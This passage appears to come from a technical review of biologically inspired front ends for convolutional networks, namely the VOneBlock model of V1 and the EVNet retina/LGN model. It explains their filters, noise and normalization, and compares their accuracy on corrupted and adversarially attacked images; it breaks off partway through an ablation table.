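Many models of V1 use a small, regular set of such filters. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*, for example, uses one wavelength and four orientations. Dapello and colleagues instead draw the filter parameters at random from published measurements of V1 neurons and freeze them. This gives a much more varied set of kernels than a first layer normally learns in training.

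Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, describe the sampling in more detail. Orientation is independent of the other parameters, but the two widths come from a joint distribution and depend on spatial frequency. The paper measures width as n = σₓf, the number of cycles within one standard deviation of the envelope, and lets n range from 0.1 to 1.585. V1 neurons that prefer high spatial frequencies tend to have a larger n. The bank therefore contains fine filters with several stripes and coarse filters with one or two, but no very fine filters with a single stripe. Drawing every parameter uniformly from the same ranges removes this pattern, and Barbulescu and colleagues found that it also made the network less accurate on corrupted images.

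The filters' spatial frequencies are specified in cycles per degree of visual angle, so converting them to pixels requires assuming how many degrees the image spans. Dapello and colleagues assume that the 224-pixel input spans 8 degrees, which gives 28 pixels per degree. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) reports that the original filters range from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree. Their waves therefore repeat every 56 pixels at the lowest frequency and every 5 pixels at the highest.

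Each kernel filters only one of the three colour channels. The convolution has a stride of 4 and produces 56 × 56 maps, the size that ResNet-50 normally produces after its first convolution and max-pooling.

### Rectification and energy

The standard VOneBlock has 512 channels, half for simple cells and half for complex cells. Let s₀ be the output of a Gabor kernel at some position. A simple-cell channel applies the same function as a ReLU:

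simple = max(0, s₀).

A complex-cell channel needs a second kernel that differs from the first only in phase, by 90°. The two form a quadrature pair, and if s₉₀ is the second kernel's output, their energy is

complex = s₀² + s₉₀².

*From receptive profiles to a metric model of V1* (2018) calls this description of complex cells the energy model. Some versions, including the one in *A model of figure ground organization incorporating local and global cues* (2020), take the square root of the sum. The result does not depend on the phase, with or without the square root.

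Dapello and colleagues pass the responses of both simple and complex cells to the rest of the network, because simple cells supply most of the connections from V1 to the next visual area, V2. Early accounts of V1 treated simple cells as only an intermediate step towards complex cells, which would make a separate simple-cell output unnecessary.

### A grating shifted by a quarter cycle

Take a kernel with a frequency of 3.5 cycles per degree, whose wave repeats every 8 pixels, and a grating with the same frequency and orientation. When the grating's bright bands line up with the kernel's bright stripes, s₀ takes its largest value, A. If the grating then moves by a phase angle δ, the outputs become

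s₀ = A cos δ and s₉₀ = A sin δ.

| Shift of the grating | s₀ | s₉₀ | Simple cell | Complex cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 | A | A² |
| 1 pixel (an eighth of a cycle) | 0.71A | 0.71A | 0.71A | A² |
| 2 pixels (a quarter cycle) | 0 | A | 0 | A² |
| 4 pixels (half a cycle) | −A | 0 | 0 | A² |

A quarter-cycle shift silences the simple cell and leaves the complex cell unchanged, because cos² δ + sin² δ = 1 for every δ.

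The effect on a whole feature map is just as large. With a stride of 4, neighbouring positions are half a cycle apart on this grating, so the values in a row of the simple-cell channel are A, 0, A, 0. After a shift of two pixels, they are 0, 0, 0, 0. Max-pooling behaved similarly in the earlier eight-number example. The complex-cell channel is A² at every position, before and after the shift.

This invariance is only approximate, because it depends on how much of the wave the envelope covers. Integrating the product of kernel and grating gives a more exact result for a cosine and sine pair:

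s₀ ∝ (1 + ε) cos δ and s₉₀ ∝ (1 − ε) sin δ, with ε = exp(−8π²n²).

For n = 0.25, ε is 0.007, and the energy varies by about 3% as the grating slides. For n = 0.1, the narrowest envelope that Barbulescu and colleagues allow, ε is 0.45 and the energy varies by a factor of seven. A kernel that narrow covers too little of a stripe pattern to separate the pattern's strength from its position.

Complex cells can also be modelled without squaring. *Object recognition in primates* sums the rectified responses of simple cells at four phases and calls this more biologically realistic than the energy model. On the same grating, the sum is A(|cos δ| + |sin δ|), which varies between A and 1.41A, so it tolerates shifts less well than the energy does.

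### Noise that stays on

A real V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same picture appears. The variance of the count roughly equals its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. Dapello and colleagues imitate this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activation.

Activations in a network have no natural unit, so they first need converting into spikes. The conversion makes the average response to an image 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, and the average activity without a stimulus 0.073 spikes, as in recorded neurons. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write the whole step as

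noisy(z) = z + N(0, |az + b|)/a,

where z is the activation, N(0, v) is a random draw with mean 0 and variance v, and the released code sets a = 0.35 and b = 0.07. An activation of 1 corresponds to 0.42 spikes, with a standard deviation of √0.42 = 0.65 spikes. Dividing by a gives noise of 1.85 in the original units, nearly twice the signal. For an activation of 10 the noise is 5.4, about half the signal.

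The noise is large for a single unit, but it is independent across the block's 512 × 56 × 56 units (about 1.6 million), so later layers can average much of it away. The Gaussian only roughly approximates a spike count. With a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.65, about a quarter of the draws are negative, which is impossible for a spike count.

The noise stays on during both training and testing, so running the network twice on the same image gives different features and can give different labels. This complicates any measure of stability, since some labels would change even with the image unchanged.

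### The transition layer and the back end

The VOneBlock outputs 512 channels, but the first group of blocks in ResNet-50 takes 64 as input. A trained 1 × 1 convolution connects them by computing, at each position, 64 weighted sums of the 512 values at that position alone. Training can therefore change which cells are combined and which are ignored, but not what any cell responds to.

This transition layer has 512 × 64 = 32,768 trained weights, more than the 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 in the 7 × 7 convolution that the VOneBlock replaces. Fixing the front end's filters therefore doesn't reduce the number of trained weights. Everything after the transition layer is a standard ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet as usual.

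The same block fits other networks with small adjustments. Dapello and colleagues also attached it to AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual areas of the brain. For EfficientNet-B0, which takes a larger map and only 32 channels, Piper and colleagues reduced the stride to 2 and the number of channels to 128 for each cell type.

### Complex cells compared with blur-pooling

Complex cells and blur-pooling both make a subsampled map less sensitive to small shifts, but they affect fine patterns differently. A strong blur applied directly to s₀ removes a fine grating because it averages the positive and negative values. The energy calculation turns the same grating into a steady signal that depends on the grating's strength but not its position.

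In practice the difference is smaller, because Zhang blurs after the ReLU. A rectified wave of amplitude A has mean A/π, so a wide enough blur would also leave a steady signal that increases with the grating's strength. His filters are too short to do this for coarse waves, but a complex cell's two kernels are wide enough for the wave it is tuned to.

*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) shows that the modulus of a complex Gabor filter's output, which is the square root of the energy, is stable under small shifts. Max-pooling the output of a real-valued Gabor filter reproduces part of that stability. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) uses this relation to modify AlexNet. It replaces max-pooling with the modulus in the 32 first-layer channels that act as Gabor filters, and keeps blur-pooling in the other 32 and in the deeper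 layers.

The VOneBlock tolerates shifts only up to about the size of each cell's envelope, and only in half of its channels. The simple-cell channels can alias. Their maps have 56 positions across 8 degrees, or 7 per degree, which puts the Nyquist limit at 3.5 cycles per degree, while the filters go up to 5.6. No low-pass filter removes frequencies above this limit before subsampling. The ResNet-50 back end then halves the map three more times, also without low-pass filtering, so a VOneNet is not shift-invariant even with its noise switched off.

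### What the model leaves out

The VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 recordings, which was more than any network with standard ImageNet training but still left well over half unexplained. A Gabor filter bank with parameters from an earlier study explained 29.6%, so the choice of parameters matters.

Dapello and colleagues name several omissions from their model. It only partly captures the processing done by the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1. It also lacks divisive normalization, in which the activity of nearby neurons scales down a neuron's response, and the influence of context outside the receptive field. Real V1 neurons exchange signals through horizontal connections, which *From receptive profiles to a metric model of V1* describes as running along an axis set by the cell's orientation, but cells in the VOneBlock do not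 affect one another. The model also gives only a spike count for a fixed window, not the time course of the response.

Many V1 neurons respond less when a grating grows beyond their receptive field, an effect called surround suppression. A VOneBlock cell cannot do this, because its kernel is close to zero outside the envelope and a larger grating adds almost nothing to the sum. Piper and colleagues compared a slightly modified VOneBlock with published measurements of V1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.97 for spatial frequency, against 0.75 for the first layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. For surround suppression, it scored 0.37 and the ResNet-50 layers scored 0.39.

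## Effects of the V1 front end on corrupted and attacked images

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without the VOneBlock, their fixed model of V1. The block made the network much harder to attack but improved accuracy on corrupted images only slightly and lowered accuracy on clean ones.

### The 2020 comparison

Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps to raise the network's error while keeping the total change below a limit. They measured the size of the change in three ways and used two strengths for each. Even the stronger attacks made only small changes. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the stronger attack could change a pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, or one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

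The comparison also included two ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained for robustness. One was trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The other was trained on images with noise designed to cause errors and on images with altered textures, and was the best available network on common corruptions at the time.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | White-box attacks | ImageNet-C | Mean of attacks and ImageNet-C |
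|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| Noise and texture training | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% |

The paper's main result is an 18-point improvement, from 27.6% to 45.6% in the last column. This averages a 34.7-point gain on attacks and a 1.2-point gain on corruptions, so nearly all of it comes from the attacks. The gain on corruptions is probably real, since it exceeds the 0.3-point variation between training runs, but the VOneNet lost 3.9 points on clean images.

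The VOneNet has the best average over attacks and corruptions, but adversarial training is 1.2 points better on attacks, and noise and texture training is 12.6 points better on corruptions. The VOneNet leads on average because each of these methods either barely improves robustness to the other kind of perturbation or reduces it.

The use of small attacks also favoured the VOneNet in the comparison with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was trained on changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, four times the largest in the test, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 13 points. The attacks lowered its accuracy by only another 10 points, compared with 21 for the VOneNet. Stronger attacks should therefore widen adversarial training's lead.

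Blur-pooling did better than the V1 front end on corrupted images. Zhang's five-weight filter raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 2.5 points on corrupted images and by 0.9 on clean ones, although he used different training runs.

### Results by type of corruption

On ImageNet-C, Dapello and colleagues found moderate gains on noise, blur and digital corruptions, but not on weather. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) give more detailed results in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*. They trained a ResNet-18 with eight versions of the VOneBlock on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the corruptions in each category. Low frequencies are below 2 cycles per degree, middle frequencies are from 2 to 5.6, and high frequencies are above 5.6.

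| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 23.2 |
| Standard VOneNet | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| Without internal noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
| Middle frequencies only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
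| High frequencies only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Simple cells only | 52.8 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| Complex cells only | 47.9 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 19.2 |

The standard VOneNet gains 7.7 points on noise and 1.6 on blur but loses slightly on weather and digital corruptions. Its worst results are on fog, where accuracy falls from 22.8% to 17.7%, and on contrast, where it falls from 10.5% to 6.2%. The block's internal noise is probably the cause, because fog and low contrast weaken the signal from the image but don't reduce the noise below a minimum level. Without the noise, accuracy recovers to 22.4% on fog and 9.2% on contrast.

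The choice of frequencies matters more than the other components. The network with only low-frequency filters loses 5.5 points when the images are blurred, because blur removes detail that its filters already discard, but it is 20 points worse than the ordinary network on clean images. Using the middle frequencies gives the highest accuracy on corrupted images of any single network, 30.0%, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 9.6 points.

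Estimates of the V1 front end's benefit without internal noise vary, even for the same back end and dataset. Baidya and colleagues found that the front end raised corruption accuracy by 4% relative to an ordinary ResNet-18, while Barbulescu and colleagues found a relative gain of 7.9%. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) reports a relative gain of 10.3%. The absolute gains are smaller because the ordinary network classifies less than a quarter of the corrupted images correctly. A relative gain of 7.9% is only 1.7 percentage points. With VGG16 as the back end, the relative gain in the 2024 study was just 2.8%.

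### What each component contributes

To find out which parts of the block matter, Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one at a time and retrained the ImageNet network. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the complete VOneNet:

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | ImageNet-C | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
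| Remove filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Remove filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Remove complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Remove simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Draw filter parameters uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Most of the resistance to attack comes from the noise. Without it, the VOneNet classifies about 20.5% of attacked images correctly, only 4 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. But the noise-free version reaches 41.5% on ImageNet-C and 74.3% on clean images, both higher than the complete VOneNet, so it is the better of the two when attacks are not a concern. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, it gains 2.7 points on corrupted images and loses 1.3 on clean ones.

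The effect of the V1 front end's noise varies by corruption, so its average effect depends on which corruptions the test includes. On Tiny ImageNet, removing the noise lowered accuracy by 5 points on noisy images and raised it by nearly 3 points on weather corruptions, leaving the overall average almost unchanged.

Simple cells matter most for corrupted images. A network without them scores 35.2% on ImageNet-C, below the ordinary ResNet-50. Complex cells help only against attacks, and removing them slightly improves accuracy on both corrupted and clean images. The pattern is the same on Tiny ImageNet, where a network with only simple cells scores 26.4% and one with only complex cells scores 19.2%. Complex cells discard phase, so they can't distinguish a light-to-dark edge from a dark-to-light one. Later layers may need that information to recognize objects in degraded images.

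In both sets of experiments, high-frequency filters improve performance on clean images but reduce it on corrupted ones. Many corruptions add false fine detail or remove real detail, so they reduce performance more in networks that rely on fine detail.

### How the noise protects against attacks

Noise alone does not explain the resistance to attack. When Dapello and colleagues added the same V1-like noise to the output of an ordinary ResNet-50's first block, again during both training and testing, the average gain was less than half of the VOneNet's 18 points. The noise contributes about 14.6 of those points when it follows the V1 filters, more than twice its contribution in the ordinary network. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the filters, because the VOneBlock also has 512 channels, compared with 64 in ResNet-50's first block.

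Su and Kempe found a similar interaction in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a strong PGD attack was about 1% with V1 filters and no noise, about 0.1% with fixed random filters followed by V1-like noise, and 9.5% with both the V1 filters and the noise.

Noise can protect a network by making the gradients unreliable, which obstructs the attack, or by leading the later layers to learn features that small changes do not disturb. To separate these effects, Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off during both the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so most of the protection comes from what the later layers learn in training.

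Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined how noise during testing helps protect against attacks. When a VOneNet processes the same picture many times, the noise spreads its responses into a cloud. A weak attack shifts this cloud, but it still overlaps with the original, so the later layers cannot reliably distinguish the attacked picture from the clean one. As attacks get stronger, the clouds separate and the protection fades.

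More noise hides larger attacks, but it also makes the clouds of different classes overlap. In a series of CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack depended on the noise level in a more complicated way. In a speech-recognition network with noise added after its model of the ear, resistance to attack peaked at an intermediate noise level. This trade-off would explain why removing the noise from the ImageNet VOneNet improved clean accuracy.

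Adversarial training keeps the responses to slightly altered versions of a picture close together as they pass through the network, whereas in VOneNets they spread out. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) reports that adversarial training also makes the path between a network's representations of successive video frames straighter than biologically inspired mechanisms do. In a VOneNet with a CORnet-S back end, this path becomes more curved after the V1 layer.

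The noise does not need to closely imitate the noise in real neurons. VOneNet's V1-like noise grows with a unit's activation. When Dapello, Feather and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise of constant strength, the network was only marginally less robust.

Su and Kempe reached the opposite conclusion because uniform Gaussian noise left accuracy under PGD at almost zero in their experiments. But their Gaussian noise was much weaker than the V1-like noise. Its standard deviation was at most 0.35, while that of the V1-like noise is √0.07/0.35 = 0.76 when a unit's activation is zero and higher when the unit is active. This difference in strength could explain their result even if the V1-like form has no special benefit.

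### Tests with stronger attacks

A defence can seem to work because it disrupts the gradients that an attacker follows, but a better attack may still succeed. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular concern with noise because each calculation of the gradient gives a different result.

Dapello and colleagues passed the gradients through the whole VOneBlock and averaged ten noisy gradients at every step. They also checked that accuracy fell steadily to 0% as the attacks grew larger, and that attacks with more steps did more damage. In the follow-up study, using more than eight gradient samples or starting the attack from several random points made no significant difference. These checks show that the gradients were useful to the attacker, though they do not rule out a stronger attack of another kind. The test with the noise switched off is better evidence, because the gradients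 are then exact.

Su and Kempe independently tested a VOneNet on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a common standard for that dataset and eight times the largest per-pixel limit in the 2020 comparison. Its accuracy was 58.7% on clean images and 9.5% under PGD, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. An adversarially trained network with nearly the same clean accuracy, 58.1%, scored 31.5% under PGD. Undefended networks usually have no resistance to attacks of this strength. The VOneNet had some, but far less than the adversarially trained network.

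Su and Kempe also tried AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The VOneNet scored 27.6% and the adversarially trained network 26.2%. These similar scores are misleading because the VOneNet's robustness can't be higher than its accuracy under the most successful attack, and PGD had already reduced that accuracy to 9.5%.

The results show that the near-tie with adversarial training does not extend to stronger attacks. They do not contradict the 2020 results, which came from tests with much smaller attacks, a larger network and larger images.

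Su and Kempe got better results by replacing the V1 filters with a scattering transform, a fixed sequence of wavelet filters, and adding uniform Gaussian noise. Their network scored 20.7% under PGD, with nearly the same clean accuracy as the VOneNet (56.3%). Fixed filters followed by noise can therefore improve resistance to attack even without being fitted to V1 data.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of VOneNets. They excluded all seven VOneNets from their study because AutoAttack would not run on them, which they attributed to altered or masked gradients. But a failure to run does not measure how robust a network is, and Su and Kempe did obtain results with a version of AutoAttack designed for noisy networks. Neither study gives the accuracy of an ImageNet VOneNet under AutoAttack, so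 the size of any overestimate is unknown.

### Does resembling V1 make a network robust?

Dapello and colleagues arrived at the VOneNet by reasoning that resemblance to V1 correlates with robustness, that the VOneBlock resembles V1, and that this resemblance makes the VOneNet robust.

The correlation behind the first step holds up well. It fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 when Dapello and colleagues made the attacks four times as strong. Hoak and colleagues also found a strong correlation across 118 networks attacked with AutoAttack. The two results are not fully independent, because both V1 scores appear to come from the same recordings of responses to textures.

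The correlation does not hold for similarity to the brain in general. Hoak and colleagues found that the average score across several visual areas explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with two later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, and found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to these areas than ordinary networks were.

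It is also unclear how robust the brain's own neurons are. Guo, Lee and colleagues designed attacks directly on neurons in the primate visual system and found that the neurons were about as susceptible as adversarially trained networks (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, 2022). Imitating these neurons could still help an ordinary network, which is much easier to attack, but there is little reason to expect it to make a network more robust than adversarial training does.

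The second step is sound by the measure that Dapello and colleagues chose, the explained variance in V1 responses. The third step is the weakest, because removing the noise hardly changes the explained variance but lowers accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 20.5%. Most of the protection therefore comes from something that explained variance does not measure.

Real neurons are noisy, so the score can fairly be criticized for not counting noise as a resemblance to V1. But the correlation is based on that score, so if the criticism is right, the correlation no longer supports the argument. Plain Gaussian noise also works almost as well as V1-like noise, which suggests that a close biological match is unnecessary.

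The best evidence for the third step concerns corruptions. Barbulescu and colleagues trained two noise-free VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet, with four training runs of each. One drew its filter parameters from measurements of V1 neurons and the other drew them uniformly from the same ranges. Here are the average accuracies:

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 57.7% | 22.1% |
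| V1 front end, uniform parameters | 55.7% | 21.8% |
| V1 front end, measured parameters | 56.6% | 23.9% |

The uniform version was worse on all 15 corruptions. Its average accuracy was 8.72% lower in relative terms (about 2 percentage points), which removed the whole benefit of the front end.

In the 2020 ImageNet study, uniform parameters also removed nearly all of the complete VOneNet's advantage on corruptions. They lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, but the whole advantage was 1.2 points. They made no clear difference to accuracy under attack. The two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest. Realistic parameters matter for the small gain on corruptions but not for the large gain on attacks.

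Even for corruptions, the benefit may come from excluding certain filters rather than from biological realism as such. Barbulescu and colleagues found that filters with very high frequencies and very small receptive fields had a large influence on later layers in the uniform network. The measured distributions contain almost no such filters. At the extreme, a filter's wave repeats every 2.8 pixels, but its envelope has a standard deviation of only 0.3 pixels across the stripes. Such a filter covers too little of the image to detect a stripe pattern and responds mainly to the brightness of individual pixels.

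Barbulescu and colleagues reject the explanation that the measured parameters act as a low-pass filter, because the network with those parameters has about as many high-frequency filters as the uniform network and does slightly better on clean images. These results do not rule out harm from the very small filters in particular. Removing only those filters from the uniform network would show whether the full match to V1 is necessary.

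A network can also gain resistance to attack without V1 filters. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared an AlexNet that had a VOneBlock with one whose layers used low-pass filtering to reduce aliasing. Both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet, and equally robust to attacks. Anti-aliasing does not protect every architecture this well. In experiments by Grabinski and colleagues, an anti-aliased ResNet-50 classified less than 1% of attacked images correctly.

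### Combining several V1 models

Since different versions of the VOneBlock help with different corruptions, Baidya and colleagues averaged the outputs of all eight. They report that this ensemble improved accuracy on corrupted images by 38% over an ordinary ResNet-18 without losing accuracy on clean images. The 38% is an average of relative gains, which gives extra weight to corruptions on which the ordinary network does badly. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by 7.8 percentage points.

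Part of the improvement comes from using eight networks instead of one. To control for this, Baidya and colleagues also tested an ensemble of eight ordinary ResNet-18s and another of eight standard VOneNets. The networks within each ensemble differed only in their random starting values and, for the VOneNets, in the filters drawn.

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 58.9% | 23.2% |
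| Eight ordinary ResNet-18s | 62.9% | 25.3% |
| Eight standard VOneNets | 56.8% | 27.9% |
| Eight different VOneNets | 59.3% | 31.0% |

The varied ensemble is 5.6 points more accurate than an ensemble of eight ordinary networks on corrupted images but 3.6 points less accurate on clean ones. The claim that it keeps its clean accuracy is therefore true only compared with a single network. The variety helps, since eight different VOneNets beat eight standard VOneNets on both clean and corrupted images.

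On corrupted images, the ensemble is only one point better than its best member, the VOneNet with middle-frequency filters. It is 10 points better than that network on clean images. Averaging lets the other members supply the fine detail that the middle frequencies lack.

Running eight networks on every image takes a lot of computation, so Baidya and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. On corrupted images, a distilled noise-free VOneNet was 13% better in relative terms than an ordinary ResNet-18, compared with about 4% before distillation. Its clean accuracy was 57.8%, about a point below the ordinary network's. Distillation had little effect on an ordinary ResNet-18 or a standard VOneNet. Baidya and colleagues infer that a single network needs the V1 filters to benefit from the ensemble, and that internal noise prevents it from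 learning from the ensemble.

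## Front ends that model the retina, inhibition and normalization

The VOneBlock, the fixed model of V1, applies its filters directly to image pixels, but V1 in the brain receives signals that have already passed through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). In 2025 Piper and colleagues therefore put a fixed model of the retina and LGN in front of the VOneBlock and called the resulting network an EVNet. Other researchers have added single mechanisms from early vision, such as inhibition or normalization, as fixed filters or trained layers.

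### The EVNet front end, step by step

The new block has only four channels. Three of them model parvocellular (P) cells, which compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. The fourth models magnocellular (M) cells, which are insensitive to colour and have larger receptive fields. Each channel goes through four steps.

1. Light adaptation subtracts the mean x̄ of the whole image from every pixel and divides by it:

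   x_LA = (x − x̄) / x̄.

   Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles both x and x̄, so the result stays the same.

2. A difference-of-Gaussians filter subtracts a broad bump from a narrow one:

   w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − (k_s/k_c) · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²).

Here r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k_s/k_c is the relative strength of the surround. Light in the centre raises the response and light in the surround lowers it, so the filter responds more to spots and edges than to uniform areas.

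3. Contrast normalization divides each response by a measure of the contrast around it:

   x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(x_DoG² ∗ w_CN))ⁿ.

The Gaussian w_CN averages the squared responses over a neighbourhood. The constant c₅₀ sets how strong the contrast must be before the division has much effect, and n sets the strength of the division.

4. A noise generator adds random noise to every unit. Its variance is smaller than the mean response, as in recordings from the LGN. The VOneBlock then adds enough noise of its own to make the total variance equal to the mean.

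The retina signals increases and decreases in light through separate ON and OFF cells. EVNet represents both with one signed number, because subtracting the OFF response from the ON response gives max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) = x.

Piper and colleagues also changed the VOneBlock. They assumed that the image spans 7 degrees of the visual field instead of 8, and they raised the highest filter frequency from 5.6 to 8.0 cycles per degree. On clean images, their VOneNet is 1.2 points more accurate than the original.

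### Fitting the block to recordings

Published models of the LGN use different formulas, so Piper and colleagues could not copy their parameters directly. Instead, they ran physiologists' experiments on the block, showing it drifting gratings of various sizes, frequencies and contrasts and measuring how strongly each cell's response rose and fell as the bands passed.

From these responses they computed six properties. Four were radii, describing the centre, the surround, and the regions of excitation and inhibition. The other two measured how far the response drops when a grating outgrows the receptive field, and how far it levels off at high contrast. An automatic search then tried 640 parameter settings for each cell type to minimize

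L = Σ [log₂(Rᵢ / r̄ᵢ)]²,

where Rᵢ is the block's value for property i and r̄ᵢ is the average in the recordings. A value twice or half the recorded one adds 1 to the loss.

The fitted centre radius of the P cells was 0.041 degrees, close to the recorded 0.042, but their fitted excitation radius was 0.094, against a recorded 0.236. Their c₅₀, n and normalization radius all ended at the upper limit of the search range, so they may reflect those limits more than the recordings. Light adaptation was originally local, but the search widened its radius until it covered nearly the whole image, and Piper and colleagues then switched to the global mean.

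### Results on ImageNet-C

These are the accuracies of three ResNet-50 versions, each averaged over three training runs:

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet | 72.9% | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% | 41.9% |

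These figures come from the paper's breakdown by type of corruption. Its summary of all robustness tests lists the ordinary network at 39.1% instead of 38.8%, which would reduce the EVNet's gain from 3.1 points to 2.8. The averages are consistent only if brightness counts as a digital corruption, so "weather" here means snow, frost and fog.

Modeling each additional stage of the visual system improves accuracy on noisy images but lowers it on clean images and those with weather corruptions. EVNet loses 5 points of accuracy on clean images, whereas Zhang's blur-pooling improves accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

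The paper's main result, a gain of 9.3 points, is an average over attacks, corruptions and changes of style such as drawings and cartoons. The gain was 20 points for attacks, 4.8 for changes of style and 2.8 for corruptions. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, accuracy was 0.4% for the ordinary network, 30.4% for the VOneNet and 38.8% for the EVNet. At 4/255, the EVNet's accuracy fell to 3.0%.

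### Why the front end helps with noise and hurts in fog

The centre of the difference-of-Gaussians filter is a small blur. For P cells its radius is 0.047 degrees, or 1.5 pixels. A Gaussian of that size reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to about 27% of its original value, the same as Zhang's five-weight filter. Unlike Zhang's filters, it acts on the image itself, where noise is still independent between pixels.

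Fog weakens the signal instead of adding fine detail. In an image with a mean brightness of 0.4, light adaptation turns a pixel of brightness 0.6 into (0.6 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.5. Fog that mixes the image half and half with a haze of brightness 0.8 changes the pixel to 0.7 and the mean to 0.6, so the adapted value falls to 0.17. The fog halved the pixel's difference from the mean, but the adapted value fell by two thirds because the haze also raised the mean.

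The internal noise makes this worse. If its variance equals the mean response, cutting the signal to a third cuts the noise only to 58% of its original level. Removing contrast normalization changed accuracy on weather corruptions by only 0.2 points, although normalization should help by amplifying weak signals. This is likely because the denominator includes the constant c₅₀. When the signal is much weaker than c₅₀, the denominator hardly changes, so the division no longer compensates for lost contrast.

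Networks without biological filters show a similar trade-off. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites earlier findings that training on images with Gaussian noise improves accuracy on images with that noise but lowers it on images with fog or low contrast. Learning to ignore fine detail makes a network depend more on coarse patterns, which fog changes most.

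In 2024, Piper and colleagues tested an earlier version of the front end on the small dataset Tiny ImageNet and found gains in every category, including weather. That version had no internal noise, which fits the explanation above. But it also adapted to local instead of global brightness, so noise is not the only possible cause of the later version's weakness.

### Does closer modelling bring more robustness?

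Dapello and colleagues concluded in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* that imitating even one stage of the visual system more precisely makes a network more robust. The EVNet results seem to support this conclusion. The EVNet scores 0.826 out of 1 for its match to the measured response properties of V1 neurons, against 0.754 for the VOneNet and 0.637 for the ordinary ResNet-50, and it is also the most robust of the three.

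The ablation results suggest the opposite. Piper and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained two networks for each variant. The attack scores in these ablations are averages over six of the weaker attacks.

| Version | Clean | Noise | Weather | All corruptions | Attacks | Match to V1 properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EVNet | 70.4% | 39.6% | 30.6% | 41.9% | 53.8% | 0.826 |
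| No P cells | 60.7% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 34.9% | 46.7% | 0.845 |
| No M cells | 70.3% | 41.1% | 30.6% | 42.1% | 54.0% | 0.763 |
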